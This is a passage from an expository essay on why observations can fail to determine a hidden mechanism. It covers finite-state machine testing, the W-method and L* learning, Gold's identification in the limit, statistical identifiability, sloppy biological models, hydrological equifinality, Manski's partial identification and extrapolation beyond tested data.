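If the first output is 0, the machine started in state 1, 2 or 3. If the experimenter then applies input 1, states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3, and no later input can reveal which of them the machine started in. If she applies input 0 instead, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4. Any two of the states are distinguishable, but each first input destroys information that the other would have revealed. Moore compared this to the uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics. With two copies of the machine in the same starting state, she could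 apply 0 to one and 1 to the other, and the two resulting outputs would identify that state.

Much of the theory of testing therefore assumes that the experimenter can reset the machine, although Ashby's exploding mine cannot be reset. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026), for example, assumes a reliable reset before every test.

### Testing when the number of states has a limit

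The rival T always has more states than S. If the experimenter knows that the box has at most m states, she can rule out long counters in advance, so a finite set of tests is enough. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) explains that this works because, with finitely many inputs and outputs, there are only finitely many machines with at most m states. For example, a machine with five states, two inputs and two outputs has a table of ten cells. Each cell holds one of five next states and one of two outputs, so there are 10^10 possible tables. For every table that behaves differently from the machine she has in mind, she chooses one input sequence that reveals the difference. A box that passes all these tests must behave like her machine on every sequence, however long.

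Ten billion tests would be impractical, but far fewer are enough. In the 1970s M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently found a way of choosing them, now called the W-method. It starts from a proposed machine with n states and assumes that the box has at most e more, or n + e in total. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) describes each test as having three parts. The first is a sequence of inputs that leads to one of the proposed machine's states. The second is a sequence of up to e + 1 inputs, and the suite includes every such sequence. The third is a sequence whose outputs help to tell the machine's states apart.

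The first and third parts alone show that the box has at least n states that behave differently, which leaves at most e others. The shortest route from the known states to any other state passes through a new state at every step, so it takes at most e inputs. The tests therefore reach every state in the box. They then add one more input, trying each possible input from each state, and the third part checks which state it leads to.

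*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a machine that reads strings of the letters a and b and accepts those whose second-to-last letter is a. This machine needs four states. If the box has at most four states, the method produces 14 test strings, including the empty one, and none is longer than four letters. A box that answers correctly on all 14 is correct on every string. This guarantee fails without the limit on states, because Moore's construction gives a 24-state machine that passes all 14 tests and is wrong about every string of five letters or more.

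The cost rises steeply with the number of extra states. According to Larrauri and Bloem (2022), in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, the number of tests grows as

n² × (number of inputs)^(e + 1).

For a five-state machine with two inputs, the W-method needs about 50 tests if the experimenter allows for no extra states, 51,000 if she allows for 10, and 52 million if she allows for 20. At one test per second, 51,000 tests would take 14 hours and 52 million would take 20 months. With ten inputs, allowing for 10 extra states requires about 2.5 trillion tests. Later methods often need fewer tests in practice, but Larrauri and Bloem note that none improves on the W-method in the worst case, because the arbitrary sequences in the middle of each test are unavoidable.

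### The combination lock

A combination lock shows why. Suppose a box has ten digit keys and a reset button, and opens for exactly one six-digit code. There are 10^6 possible codes, but the machine inside needs only eight states. Seven record how many correct digits it has received, from zero to six, and one records that a digit was wrong.

Every wrong code leaves the box closed, so the experimenter learns only that the right code is a different one. On average she will need about half a million attempts. If she already knows that some code opens the box, in the worst case she will need 999,999 failures to be sure that the last remaining code is correct. If the box might instead be sealed, with keys that do nothing, she has to try the last code too. Adding a seventh digit adds one state to the machine and multiplies the number of codes by ten.

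No strategy avoids this. Dana Angluin proved it in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) by imagining an opponent who has not yet chosen the code and answers "no" to every attempt as long as at least two codes remain. Each attempt rules out at most one code, and the answers are consistent with every code that remains. For codes made of n zeros and ones, the opponent can force 2^n − 1 attempts on a machine with only n + 2 states.

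Locks are unusual machines, however. *Automata, experiments with*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives figures for deciding which of two possible states a machine started in. This can take r − 1 inputs for a machine with r states, but for almost all machines it takes no more than about log log r + 4, where the bases of the logarithms depend on the numbers of inputs and outputs. With 1,000 states, two inputs and two outputs, that is 999 inputs in the worst case and at most about seven in nearly every case. The same article adds that no algorithm can decipher every machine with an unknown number of states, but that algorithms can decipher a large part of them.

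"Almost all" here refers to a count of all possible tables. It would reassure an experimenter whose box had a table drawn at random, but people design devices, and the lock's designer chose one of the rare tables on purpose.

### Where the limit could come from

All of these guarantees depend on a limit on the number of states, and the experimenter needs a basis for that limit. In *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, Vaandrager and Melse (2024) find the long interest in the W-method and its relatives "somewhat surprising", because for a black box there is usually "no sensible way" to limit the states to a small number. Each additional two-valued variable inside the box can double the number of states. If the experimenter is right about the five states but has overlooked one on-off switch, the box may have ten states, and covering the extra five takes about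 1,600 tests. Two overlooked switches raise the number of tests to 1.6 million, and three raise it to 1.7 trillion.

The engineer Frederick Hennie wrote in 1964 that further work was needed before experiments could deal with machines whose number of states might "increase appreciably". Vasilevskii and Chow did not solve this problem, because their test suites still grow exponentially with the number of extra states.

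Vaandrager and Melse propose limiting how far away the box's states are instead of how many there are. They assume that every state can be reached by one of a known list of input sequences followed by at most k arbitrary inputs. One of their examples, a model of the software that handles internet connections in the FreeBSD operating system, has 55 states and 13 inputs. For this model, setting k = 2 allows boxes with as many as 9,309 states. They also proved that the W-method's existing tests cover this much larger class. By the formula above, the suite for two extra states has several million tests. Passing them was already known to rule out faulty boxes with up to 57 states. The proof shows that it also rules out faulty boxes with thousands of states, if every state is at most two inputs from one that a listed sequence reaches.

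Some later methods save tests by relying more heavily on the number of states, and they lose this wider guarantee. One of them produces only five tests for the turnstile, which are enough to identify it among all machines with at most three states. But Vaandrager and Melse give a five-state machine that passes all five tests and fails when someone inserts a coin, pushes, inserts another coin and pushes again. Every state of this machine can be reached with at most one input from one of the two states the tester knows about.

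The new assumption is more plausible for ordinary programming errors than for locks. The open state of the six-digit lock is six inputs from the start, so someone who knows only the starting state would still have to set k to 6 and try all million codes.

Other recent work relies on assumptions about the layout of the machine. In an example from Kruger and colleagues, a drinks machine has a coin slot and buttons for coffee, espresso and tea. A tester has a partly wrong model in which the espresso and tea buttons do nothing. Allowing for two extra states, the W-method produces 112 tests. If the tester leaves those two buttons out of the middle part of each test, only 12 remain. The tester's reason for leaving out espresso is mistaken, because that button works after two coins, but the 12 tests still include one that exposes the error in the model. Kruger and colleagues point out that such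 assumptions can't be checked from outside the machine, so they mix several reduced suites and turn increasingly to those that have already found errors.

Sometimes the assumption comes from knowledge of how a type of device works. For example, once a network connection has closed, every further message produces an error, so a test can stop at the first error. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) found in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* that such knowledge speeds up learning about tenfold when it is limited and by several orders of magnitude when it is detailed. Even so, they say that learning a complete model of a large real system within a day is often not feasible.

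### Learning with a teacher

The W-method checks a proposed model. In 1987, Angluin studied how a learner could construct one by asking a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks how the machine responds to a particular input sequence, which an experimenter can find out by trying it. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete model and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, an input sequence to which the model and the machine respond differently.

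In *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager work through an example with a machine that sells coffee for two coins. The learner first tries one coin, then the coffee button on its own, and sees no response to either. Her first model has a single state and never responds. The teacher rejects it with a counterexample in which two coins followed by the button produce coffee. This shows that having no coins, one coin and two coins are three different states. Pressing the button identifies the state with two coins, and adding a coin before pressing it distinguishes the other two. The learner then tries each input from each state, uses the same short sequences to identify the state it leads to, and proposes a three-state model, which the teacher accepts.

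Angluin's L* algorithm identifies any finite-state machine in this way, using a number of queries polynomial in the number of states, n, and the length of the longest counterexample, m. Neither type of query is enough for this on its own. The best current algorithms need at most n − 1 equivalence queries and on the order of kn² + n log m membership queries, where k is the number of inputs. For the eight-state lock, this comes to several hundred queries instead of a million.

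The saving comes entirely from the teacher. If the learner proposes a machine that never opens, the teacher has to answer with a sequence that opens the hidden machine, which reveals the code. A real black box has no such teacher, so practitioners replace the equivalence query with test suites like those of the W-method, which again require an assumption about the number or arrangement of states.

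A learner can also test the model on randomly chosen sequences. If the model is wrong on at least a fraction ε of the sequences, weighted by how likely each is to be drawn, the chance that q independent draws all miss the errors is at most (1 − ε)^q. A model that is wrong on at least 1% of them therefore has less than a 1% chance of passing 500 tests. Angluin showed that replacing equivalence queries with enough random draws makes identification probably approximately correct instead of exact, which means that, with high probability, the learner's model is wrong on few of the sequences she is likely to draw. By that standard, "this box never opens" is an excellent approximation of the lock, since it is right about 999,999 codes in a million.

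### Being right without knowing it

Exact identification requires the learner to stop and announce the right answer. E. Mark Gold proposed a weaker standard in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). The learner receives an endless stream of data and makes a guess after each item. She succeeds if, from some point on, her guess is right and never changes. Nobody tells her when she has reached that point or whether any of her guesses was correct.

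Finite-state machines meet this standard even if there is no limit on their size. Suppose the learner can reset the box and tries every input sequence, shortest first. She also lists all finite-state machines with the right inputs and outputs, for instance in order of their number of states. She always guesses the first machine on the list that fits everything she has seen.

Some machine on the list behaves exactly like the box. Only finitely many machines come before the first one that does, and each of them differs from the box on some sequence. After a finite time she will have tried all of those sequences, so every earlier machine will have failed and she will settle on the right one for good. The argument works for any order that eventually includes every machine, so it gives no reason to put the machines with the fewest states first.

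A learner can guess correctly without being able to confirm it. This is consistent with Moore's theorem, because at every stage machines further down the list of candidates still fit the same data. Suppose a learner first guesses that a box with number keys never opens, then tries longer and longer codes. If the box is sealed, she was right from the start, but however long she continues, her record will look just like that of someone who has not yet reached the code. Even then, she is right only about the box's behaviour. Finding the mechanism would take another kind of observation, such as looking inside the box.

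Even this standard cannot be met for wider classes of machine. Gold showed that no learning program can identify, in the limit, every sequence of zeros and ones that a computer program could generate. Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, argues for a related limit on prediction. For any program F that predicts the next digit of a sequence from the digits so far, there is a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of F's prediction. F is wrong about every digit, even though a computer can generate the sequence by running F and reversing its predictions.

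Some restricted classes can be identified in the limit, such as the primitive recursive sequences, which come from programs where the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop begins. Gold's results are less favourable for black boxes that respond to the learner's inputs. Svozil reports that finite-state boxes can be identified in the limit, but primitive recursive ones cannot.

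The type of data also matters. Gold was mainly interested in how children learn a language, and in one version of his problem the learner hears only correct sentences and is never told that a sentence is incorrect. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) calls his results for this case "drastically negative", since they rule out learning essentially every interesting collection of languages that includes an infinite language.

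A lock that records only successful codes raises the same problem. Suppose the codes can be of any length, and either a finite set of them opens the lock or all of them do. A learner who always guesses that only the codes in the log work will be wrong forever if every code works. If she switches to "every code works" after fifty different successes, she may still be wrong, because a lock that opens for only those fifty would have produced the same log. No later entry could show her the mistake, since the log leaves out failures.

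## When unlimited data still fit several models

Each of Moore's rival machines differs from the original in some longer experiment, so more data would eventually eliminate it. Other rivals would fit as well as the original no matter how much data an experimenter collected in a given way. Statisticians study these cases as problems of identifiability.

A statistical model usually has adjustable numbers, called parameters. Let θ stand for one particular choice of all of them. Each θ gives a probability distribution P_θ, which assigns a probability to every possible set of data. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, call a model identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions:

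θ₁ ≠ θ₂ implies P_θ₁ ≠ P_θ₂.

Unlimited data can reveal at most the probability distribution of the results. As the observations are repeated, the frequency of each result approaches its probability. If two parameter values produce the same distribution, no amount of data can show which one is true.

### A law that contains only a product

Suppose someone lands on an unexplored planet and hangs a sealed crate from a spring scale. The reading is the crate's mass a multiplied by the strength of gravity b. If the reading is 1, in suitable units, then a and b could both be 1, or a could be 2 and b 0.5, or they could be any other pair of positive numbers whose product is 1. If the scale is noisy, a million weighings will give a very precise value for ab, but a could still be any positive number.

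Adding a known mass of 1 to the crate can separate the two. The new reading is (a + 1)b, which is 2 for the pair (1, 1) and 1.5 for the pair (2, 0.5). The increase equals b, and dividing the first reading by b gives a.

Weighing a second crate of unknown mass would help less. The two readings give the ratio of the masses, but doubling both masses and halving b would leave both readings unchanged. So observing systems with different values of a determines b only if the experimenter already knows something about those values, such as one of them or the difference between them.

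Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, built a simulated universe with this problem to study AI agents that do science. Two bodies carry hidden charges that affect their motion only through the product of the charges, so charges of 1 and 1 produce exactly the same paths as charges of 2 and 0.5. Someone who watches a single pair of bodies can treat the product as part of a constant in the force law and has no reason to think that charges exist. Watching several pairs with different charges gives them a reason, because no single constant fits every pair. Even then, the individual charges remain unknown, because doubling every charge and dividing the force law's constant by four leaves the paths unchanged.

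Their program detects such problems by calculating how the predictions respond to small changes in the parameters. At a = b = 1, raising both by 0.01 moves the product from 1 to 1.0201, while raising a and lowering b by 0.01 moves it only to 0.9999. If a combined change has no first-order effect in any permitted experiment, this suggests that those experiments cannot fix the parameters. The program must check further, because this test can mislead at exceptional values. The result determines whether an agent that has stopped improving should keep searching, run another experiment of the same kind or find a different kind.

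Shetty and Braga-Neto applied the program to 62 standard systems of equations with unknown constants. The existing data identified the constants in 60 of them, and adding one more starting condition would have identified them in another. The remaining system describes a capacitor charging through a resistor. Its charge q changes at the rate (V − q/C)/R, where V is the voltage, C the capacitance and R the resistance. Doubling V and R while halving C leaves this rate unchanged, so measurements of the charge alone cannot determine V, C and R individually.

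They also found two simulated worlds in a published benchmark where an explanation could earn full marks only by making a distinction that no permitted experiment could reveal. AI systems predicted the motion accurately in 15 cases in those worlds, and all 15 explanations failed. In identifiable worlds, 5 of 9 explanations failed. The comparison is small, but it shows how a test of explanation can penalise an agent for missing something that was never in its data.

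### An error rate that more data cannot lower

Suppose two models, M₁ and M₂, give the same distribution of data but different answers, a₁ and a₂, to some question. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, proves that any method of answering from the data is wrong with probability at least 1/2 under one model or the other. The proof is short:

1. Let p₁ be the probability that the method gives the answer a₁, and p₂ the probability that it gives a₂. The method uses only the data, which have the same distribution under both models, so p₁ and p₂ are the same whichever model is true.
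2. The method gives one answer at a time, so p₁ + p₂ is at most 1.
3. The method is wrong with probability 1 − p₁ if M₁ is true, and 1 − p₂ if M₂ is true. These add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

The argument does not depend on the number of observations, so the bound is the same for ten as for ten billion. Someone who always answers that the crate's mass is 1 is always right when the true pair is (1, 1) and always wrong when it is (2, 0.5). Choosing between the two answers by coin toss gives an error rate of 1/2 in both cases, and no method has a lower worst-case error rate. With k models that all give different answers, the same reasoning gives a bound of 1 − 1/k, which is 90% for ten models.

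This limit applies to the worst case and does not mean that half of all such answers are wrong. If we have good reason to think M₁ is nine times as probable as M₂, someone who answers a₁ can expect to be wrong one time in ten. But the reason has to come from outside the data, as it did for Earman's equivalent theories.

The bound also applies only to questions on which the models disagree. McCormick calls a question "identified" if every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions gives the same answer. The crate's weight is identified even though its mass is not. An experimenter who has tried all eight settings of the master-switch box knows when the lamp will light, but not whether the socket is live when the lamp is off.

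McCormick's main example is Gregor Mendel's work on peas. Mendel crossed plants that had round yellow peas with plants that had wrinkled green ones, and all the offspring were round and yellow. When he bred from these hybrids, round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas appeared in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. He proposed that each plant has two hereditary factors for shape and two for colour and passes on one of each at random, and that a single factor for round or yellow is enough to produce that trait.

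McCormick compares Mendel's account with a rival model that has no inheritance. Each pea is round with probability 3/4 and, independently, yellow with probability 3/4. The chance of a round yellow pea is 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and the other three chances are 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16, as in Mendel's account. Counting more peas from this cross could never distinguish the two models, but crossing the hybrids with wrinkled green plants would, because Mendel's account predicts equal numbers of all four types for that cross, while the rival still predicts 9:3:3:1.

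### Impossible in principle or only in practice

A parameter is structurally non-identifiable if even unlimited, noise-free data would leave it undetermined. It is practically non-identifiable if the finite, noisy data available leave it too uncertain to be useful. The crate's mass is structurally non-identifiable in the original experiment, so better scales would not help determine it.

*Delineating Parameter Unidentifiabilities in Complex Models* (2016) gives the damped oscillator as an example of a structural problem. Ashby's two machines both follow the equation ax″ + bx′ + kx = input. If someone pulls the wheel aside and lets it swing with no input, the right side is zero, so multiplying a, b and k by the same number doesn't change the motion. The motion determines only their ratios, but applying a known input determines all three.

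Sometimes the data cannot determine the structure of a model as well as its numbers. The 2014 review *Reverse engineering and identification in systems biology* describes a result by Craciun and Pantea that even perfect measurements of every substance over time may not determine the rates of chemical reactions, or which reactions are taking place. Similarly, a population that grows by 2% a year may have 3% births and 1% deaths, 10% births and 8% deaths, or 2% births and no deaths. A record of the total population cannot distinguish these cases if the population is large enough for random fluctuations to be negligible.

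Other structural problems are harmless. Preston and colleagues give the example of a quantity that follows exp(−θ₁t) + exp(−θ₂t), such as the combined amount of two decaying substances. Perfect data would show that the decay rates are, say, 1 and 3, but not which substance has which. If the labels mean nothing, the experimenter can call the larger rate θ₁.

For practical non-identifiability, they use the function f(θ) = 1 + 1/θ. Changing θ from 1 to 2 moves the output from 2 to 1.5, which is easy to detect. Changing it from 100 to 200 moves the output only from 1.01 to 1.005. If each measurement has a typical error of 0.01, averaging about a hundred measurements would distinguish θ = 100 from θ = 200. Distinguishing 10,000 from 20,000 with the same confidence would take about a million. Enough data could in principle determine any value of θ, but the number of measurements needed grows very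 quickly as θ increases.

Someone who only wants to predict f does not need to know whether θ is 10,000 or 20,000. But Preston and colleagues warn that parameters with little effect on the data used for fitting can become critical when someone uses the model in other conditions.

A case from genetics is similar to the crate. Cells often copy a gene in bursts, and the average production rate is the number of bursts per minute times the number of copies per burst. *Analysis and design of single-cell experiments to harvest fluctuation information* estimated this rate from one set of distorted measurements as 1.04 per minute, with an uncertainty of 0.16. The same data gave a burst size of 5.0 with an uncertainty of 5.8, and a burst frequency of 1.1 with an uncertainty of 2.8. A simpler model with no bursts fitted the data nearly as well.

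### Sloppy models in biology

Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, found that practical problems of this kind are widespread. They examined 17 published models of biological processes, such as daily rhythms, metabolism and signalling inside cells. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters, mostly chemical reaction rates.

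For each model, they calculated how much the output changes when the parameters change, alone or in combination. The parameter values that fit almost equally well form roughly an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched by different amounts in different directions. Small parameter changes along the short, "stiff" axes spoil the fit, while large changes along the long, "sloppy" axes barely affect it. The sensitivity along each axis is measured by an eigenvalue, and the axis's length is proportional to one over the square root of that eigenvalue. In 16 of the 17 models, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the longest axis was more than a thousand times as long as the shortest.

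One of the models describes how rat cells respond to growth factors. Earlier researchers had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 measurements from 14 experiments. The fit did not determine any parameter to better than a factor of 50. Yet it gave a narrow prediction for the activity of a protein called ERK after someone blocks one branch of the signalling network, because the data had fixed the combinations of parameters that mattered for that prediction. Experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions.

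Measuring the parameters one by one would have been much less efficient. The ERK prediction depends on 24 of them, and Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that matching the precision of the fit would require measuring all 24 to within 25%. If 23 were known that well and the last only to within a factor of 1,000, the prediction would probably be useless. They concluded that modellers should worry less about parameters and more about predictions.

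Their critics thought this too pessimistic about parameters. In *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design*, Hagen, White and Tidor (2013) took the same 48-parameter model and used a computer to choose informative experiments from about 150,000 candidates, which varied the doses of growth factor and the amounts of up to three proteins. After one initial experiment and six chosen ones, the calculated uncertainty was below 10% for every parameter, and no parameter was wrong by more than 30%. But the experiments were simulated. Each supplied 100 readings for each of 32 substances, and the data came from a model with exactly the same equations as the one they were fitting.

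White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, removed that last advantage by generating data from a more detailed model with 70 parameters. They then fitted the 48-parameter model to five experiments that an earlier study had chosen to estimate its parameters precisely. A good fit to the 7,000 data points would have had a total squared error of about 7,000, in units of the noise, but the best they found was 96,000. The calculated uncertainty in the parameters was still under 40%, but the model could no longer predict anything useful, because the new experiments were sensitive to details it left out. They found a milder version of this problem with real data on how irradiated cells repair their DNA, where a model that fitted 19 experiments tolerably well could not fit 35.

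Sloppiness is different from non-identifiability. Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, showed that one can estimate every parameter of a model with very unequal sensitivities if even the lowest sensitivity is high enough for the data. Not every fitted model is sloppy, either. In *Duplication-divergence inspired model for growing scientific collaboration networks* (2026), the eigenvalues differ by a factor of only about 100. Gutenkunst and colleagues had already noted that sloppiness depends on the data as well as the model. By "universal" they meant that sloppiness has a common deep cause, and they accepted that some models might not be sloppy.

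A sloppy model can predict well even though its output barely changes when most of its parameters change. Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating is not always understanding*, point out that reproducing the output is then weak evidence for the processes those parameters describe. They compare two models of cell division in frog embryos that produce similar oscillations. One has 13 free parameters and follows a chain of enzymes step by step. The other has only three, because it replaces part of the chain with a switch-like response that experimenters have measured.

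### Equifinality in hydrology

Hydrologists ran into the same difficulty with models that predict river flow from rainfall. If 100 mm of rain falls on a valley and 60 mm reaches the river, 30 mm may have evaporated and 10 mm seeped into deep rock, or 10 mm may have evaporated and 30 mm seeped. Both explanations give the same river flow, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if someone cut down the trees.

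The British hydrologist Keith Beven called this equifinality, a term from general systems theory for reaching the same end state by different routes. In *A Manifesto for the Equifinality Thesis* (2006), he argued that many parameter sets and model structures may represent a river basin acceptably, so modellers should stop looking for a single best one. He and Andrew Binley had proposed an alternative in 1992. The modeller draws thousands of parameter sets at random from plausible ranges, runs the model with each, and rejects those that fit the river's record worse than a chosen standard. The remaining sets all contribute to the forecast, weighted by how well they fit.

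Beven's critics objected that the modeller chooses both the standard and the weights. A looser standard accepts more parameter sets, so some equifinality may come more from the modeller's choice of standard than from limits in the data. Pietro Mantovan and Ezio Todini argued in 2006 that the informal weights are inconsistent with the rules of probability, and that using them can fail to extract the information in additional data. Jery Stedinger and colleagues added in 2008 that the method gives sound results only if the weights come from a correct statistical description of the errors.

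Beven replied that nobody has such a description, because a river model's errors come largely from faults in the model and the rainfall data, and do not behave like independent random noise. Treating them as independent noise would make the modeller far too confident in rejecting good parameter sets. The result of White and colleagues gives this reply some support, since their parameters looked well determined in a model that was wrong.

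Models with too many parameters also produce equifinality. Anthony Jakeman and George Hornberger found in 1993 that records of rainfall and river flow usually contain enough information to estimate only a handful of parameters. A modeller who uses many more should expect many equally good fits. Removing the extra parameters would make the rest identifiable, but it would not show where the missing 40 mm went.

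### Settling for a range

When data cannot fix a quantity, they may still limit it. The economist Charles Manski developed this idea, called partial identification, from the late 1980s. Suppose researchers want the average of some outcome that always lies between 0 and 1. They observe it for 80% of a population, where it averages 0.5, and know nothing about the other 20%. If m is the unknown average among the missing people, the overall average is

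0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × m = 0.4 + 0.2m.

Since m lies between 0 and 1, the overall average can be any value from 0.4 to 0.6. Surveying more people would give more precise estimates of the 80% and the 0.5, but the range will stay 0.2 wide if a fifth of the population never responds.

The data already show that the average is above 0.3, but not whether it is above 0.5. Assumptions can narrow the range. If the missing people average no more than the others, the upper limit falls to 0.5. If they are just like the others, the average is exactly 0.5. The data cannot test either assumption, because they contain nothing about the missing people. Stronger assumptions give sharper but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski called the law of decreasing credibility.

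In *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990), Manski applied the same reasoning to treatment effects. Suppose half of a group of patients choose to take a drug and 70% of them recover, while 40% of the others recover. Nobody observes what would have happened to each patient under the other choice. If everyone had taken the drug, the recovery rate would have been at least 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and at most 0.85. If nobody had, it would have been between 0.2 and 0.7. The drug's effect on the recovery rate therefore lies between 0.35 − 0.7 = −0.35 and 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.65.

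Without further assumptions, a range calculated this way is always 1 wide and includes zero. So however many patients there are, records of their choices alone can never establish that a treatment helps. Critics complain that such ranges are often too wide to guide a decision. Manski answered that the width shows how much of a sharper conclusion comes from assumptions. Even unlimited data can also leave open which of two correlated variables causes the other.

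### Chance or a fixed rule

Rival models can disagree about whether events happen by chance, as well as about numbers. In *Are Deterministic Descriptions and Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?* (2009), the philosopher Charlotte Werndl showed that some models in which the present fully determines the future produce the same observations as models that involve chance.

A simple example starts with a number x between 0 and 1. Each step doubles x and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 is followed by 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. An instrument shows 0 if x is below one half and 1 otherwise, so here it reads 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. These readings are the binary digits of the starting number. If the starting number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each possible series of n readings comes from an interval of starting numbers of length 1/2ⁿ, and so has probability 1/2ⁿ. Tosses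 of a fair coin have the same probabilities. No series of readings could therefore distinguish this process from coin tosses, even though it follows a fixed rule and chance enters only in the starting number.

A finer instrument that shows which quarter x is in would rule out the coin. After a reading in the first quarter, for example, the next is always in the first or second. But a different random process, which picks with equal probability between the two quarters that can follow the current one, matches these readings perfectly. A similar random process exists for any instrument with finite precision. Werndl's results also cover more realistic cases, including some models of colliding balls that obey Newton's laws.

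No single random process in this example matches every possible instrument. The philosopher John Winnie argued that this favours the deterministic model. Werndl accepted the argument in 2013 for observations of unlimited precision, but said that it fails in practice, where precision is limited. For colliding balls, she thought a better reason to prefer determinism was that Newton's laws have succeeded for many similar systems, which supports the Newtonian model but not its random rival. Laudan and Leplin described this kind of indirect evidence. It doesn't help with a system unlike any we already understand.

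### One at a time or all at once

Psychologists faced a similar problem over whether the mind handles several items in series (one after another) or in parallel (all at once). In an experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1966, people memorised a list of up to six digits and then said whether a test digit was on it. Each additional digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to their response time. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the memorised ones in series. He reasoned that if they made all the comparisons in parallel, each extra digit should not add a constant amount of time.

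James Townsend showed in the early 1970s that a parallel process can produce the same times as a serial one if it has a fixed total capacity. Suppose a comparison at full speed takes 38 milliseconds on average and is equally likely to finish at any moment, however long it has been running. The serial process runs the comparisons one at a time, each at full speed. In the parallel process, all the remaining comparisons share the capacity equally, and when one finishes, the others divide its share.

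When k comparisons remain in the parallel process, each runs at 1/k of full speed. The chance that one of them finishes in the next millisecond equals the chance for a single comparison at full speed, because k × 1/k = 1. The wait for the next finish therefore has the same distribution in the parallel and serial processes, and both take 38n milliseconds on average for a list of n digits. If the serial process takes the digits in random order, the order in which they finish also has the same probabilities in both. Running Sternberg's experiment on more people could not distinguish the two processes.

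In 1995, Townsend and Georgie Nozawa described an experiment that could. The experimenter makes each of two items easy or hard independently, for instance by changing its brightness. Suppose for simplicity that an easy item always takes 100 milliseconds and a hard one 200.

| Items | In series, both needed | In parallel, both needed | In parallel, first one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy and easy | 200 | 100 | 100 |
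| easy and hard | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| hard and easy | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| hard and hard | 400 | 200 | 200 |

Adding the times in the top and bottom rows and subtracting the two in the middle gives 0 for the serial process, −100 if people work in parallel and need both items, and +100 if they work in parallel and can stop at the first. Townsend and Nozawa proved that the sign follows the same pattern for average times when the durations vary at random, and that the full distribution of times gives more information. Their experiments, in which people detected dots of light, pointed to parallel processing. When Townsend and Mario Fifić used a similar design to study memory in 2004, they found signs of serial search in some people and parallel search in others.

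The method assumes selective influence, meaning that making one item harder slows only the processing of that item. Ami Eidels and colleagues showed in 2011 that parallel processes that help or hinder each other can produce different patterns than independent processes do.

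## Inputs outside the tested range

Data can also leave a question open because none were collected under the relevant conditions. For example, doctors may want to know how a drug affects infants when it has been tested only in adults. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, contrast this with an engineer who measures the strength of gravity in a laboratory and uses it to calculate the energy needed to launch a rocket. The engineer can use the laws of physics to apply the laboratory measurement to the rocket, but doctors have no comparable law for applying results from adults to infants.

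A program that fits a curve to data usually looks for the curve with the smallest total error. Only measured points contribute to that total, so raising or lowering the curve anywhere else does not change the error. According to *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities* (2021), the curve's shape outside the tested range is therefore arbitrary unless something restricts which curves the program may choose.

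Pfister and Bühlmann describe three kinds of assumption that allow predictions outside the tested range. One can assume that the relationship has the same form everywhere, such as a straight line, or that it has a more general property, such as never decreasing or repeating at regular intervals. One can also rely on knowledge of the mechanism.

Suppose a pan of water warms by 10°C a minute for seven minutes, from 20°C to 90°C, and we want to know its temperature three minutes later. If it keeps warming at the same rate, it will be 120°C. If we assume only that the water won't cool while the burner is on, it will be at least 90°C. Someone who knows that water in an open pan boils at about 100°C will predict about 100°C. All three assumptions fit the seven minutes of data, and nothing in those data suggests that the water is about to boil.

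### Changing a model where there are no data

McCormick gives a formal version of this point. Suppose that all the data lie on some set X, such as a line drawn across a plane of possible inputs. Suppose also that the class of models under consideration is flexible, in the sense that adding a smooth bump to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Then for any function f in the class and any open region U that does not touch X, the class contains another function g that equals f everywhere on X but differs from it somewhere in U. The proof takes three steps:

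1. Choose a ball inside U. It contains no points of X.
2. Choose a smooth function φ that equals 1 at the centre of the ball and 0 everywhere outside it.
3. Let g = f + cφ, where c is any number except zero.

Since φ is zero on X, f and g fit the data equally well. At the centre of the ball they differ by c, which can be as large as we like in either direction. A fifth measurement could rule out the polynomials that matched y = x at four points, but no number of measurements within the tested range can distinguish f from g.

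It may seem that requiring the curve to be smooth would rule out such bumps. But one suitable bump is

φ = exp(1 − 1/(1 − r²)) for r < 1, and φ = 0 otherwise,

where r is the distance from the centre divided by the ball's radius. It falls from 1 at the centre to 0.72 halfway out and 0.01 at nine tenths of the way, and it joins the flat part with no corner or jump in the curve or in any of its rates of change. To exclude it, we would need a limit on how fast the curve may change. Assuming a fixed form would also work. For instance, a polynomial that is zero along a whole stretch of a line must be zero along the entire line, so nobody can add a bump to a polynomial and still have a polynomial.

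McCormick argues that this matters most when there are many inputs, because they tend to move together and leave most combinations untried. In one of his simulations, a second input closely follows the first, so the data lie near a diagonal line. He trained three types of learning program on such data to show that models can predict almost equally well along the diagonal but disagree about what happens when someone changes only the second input.

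### Gaps and edges

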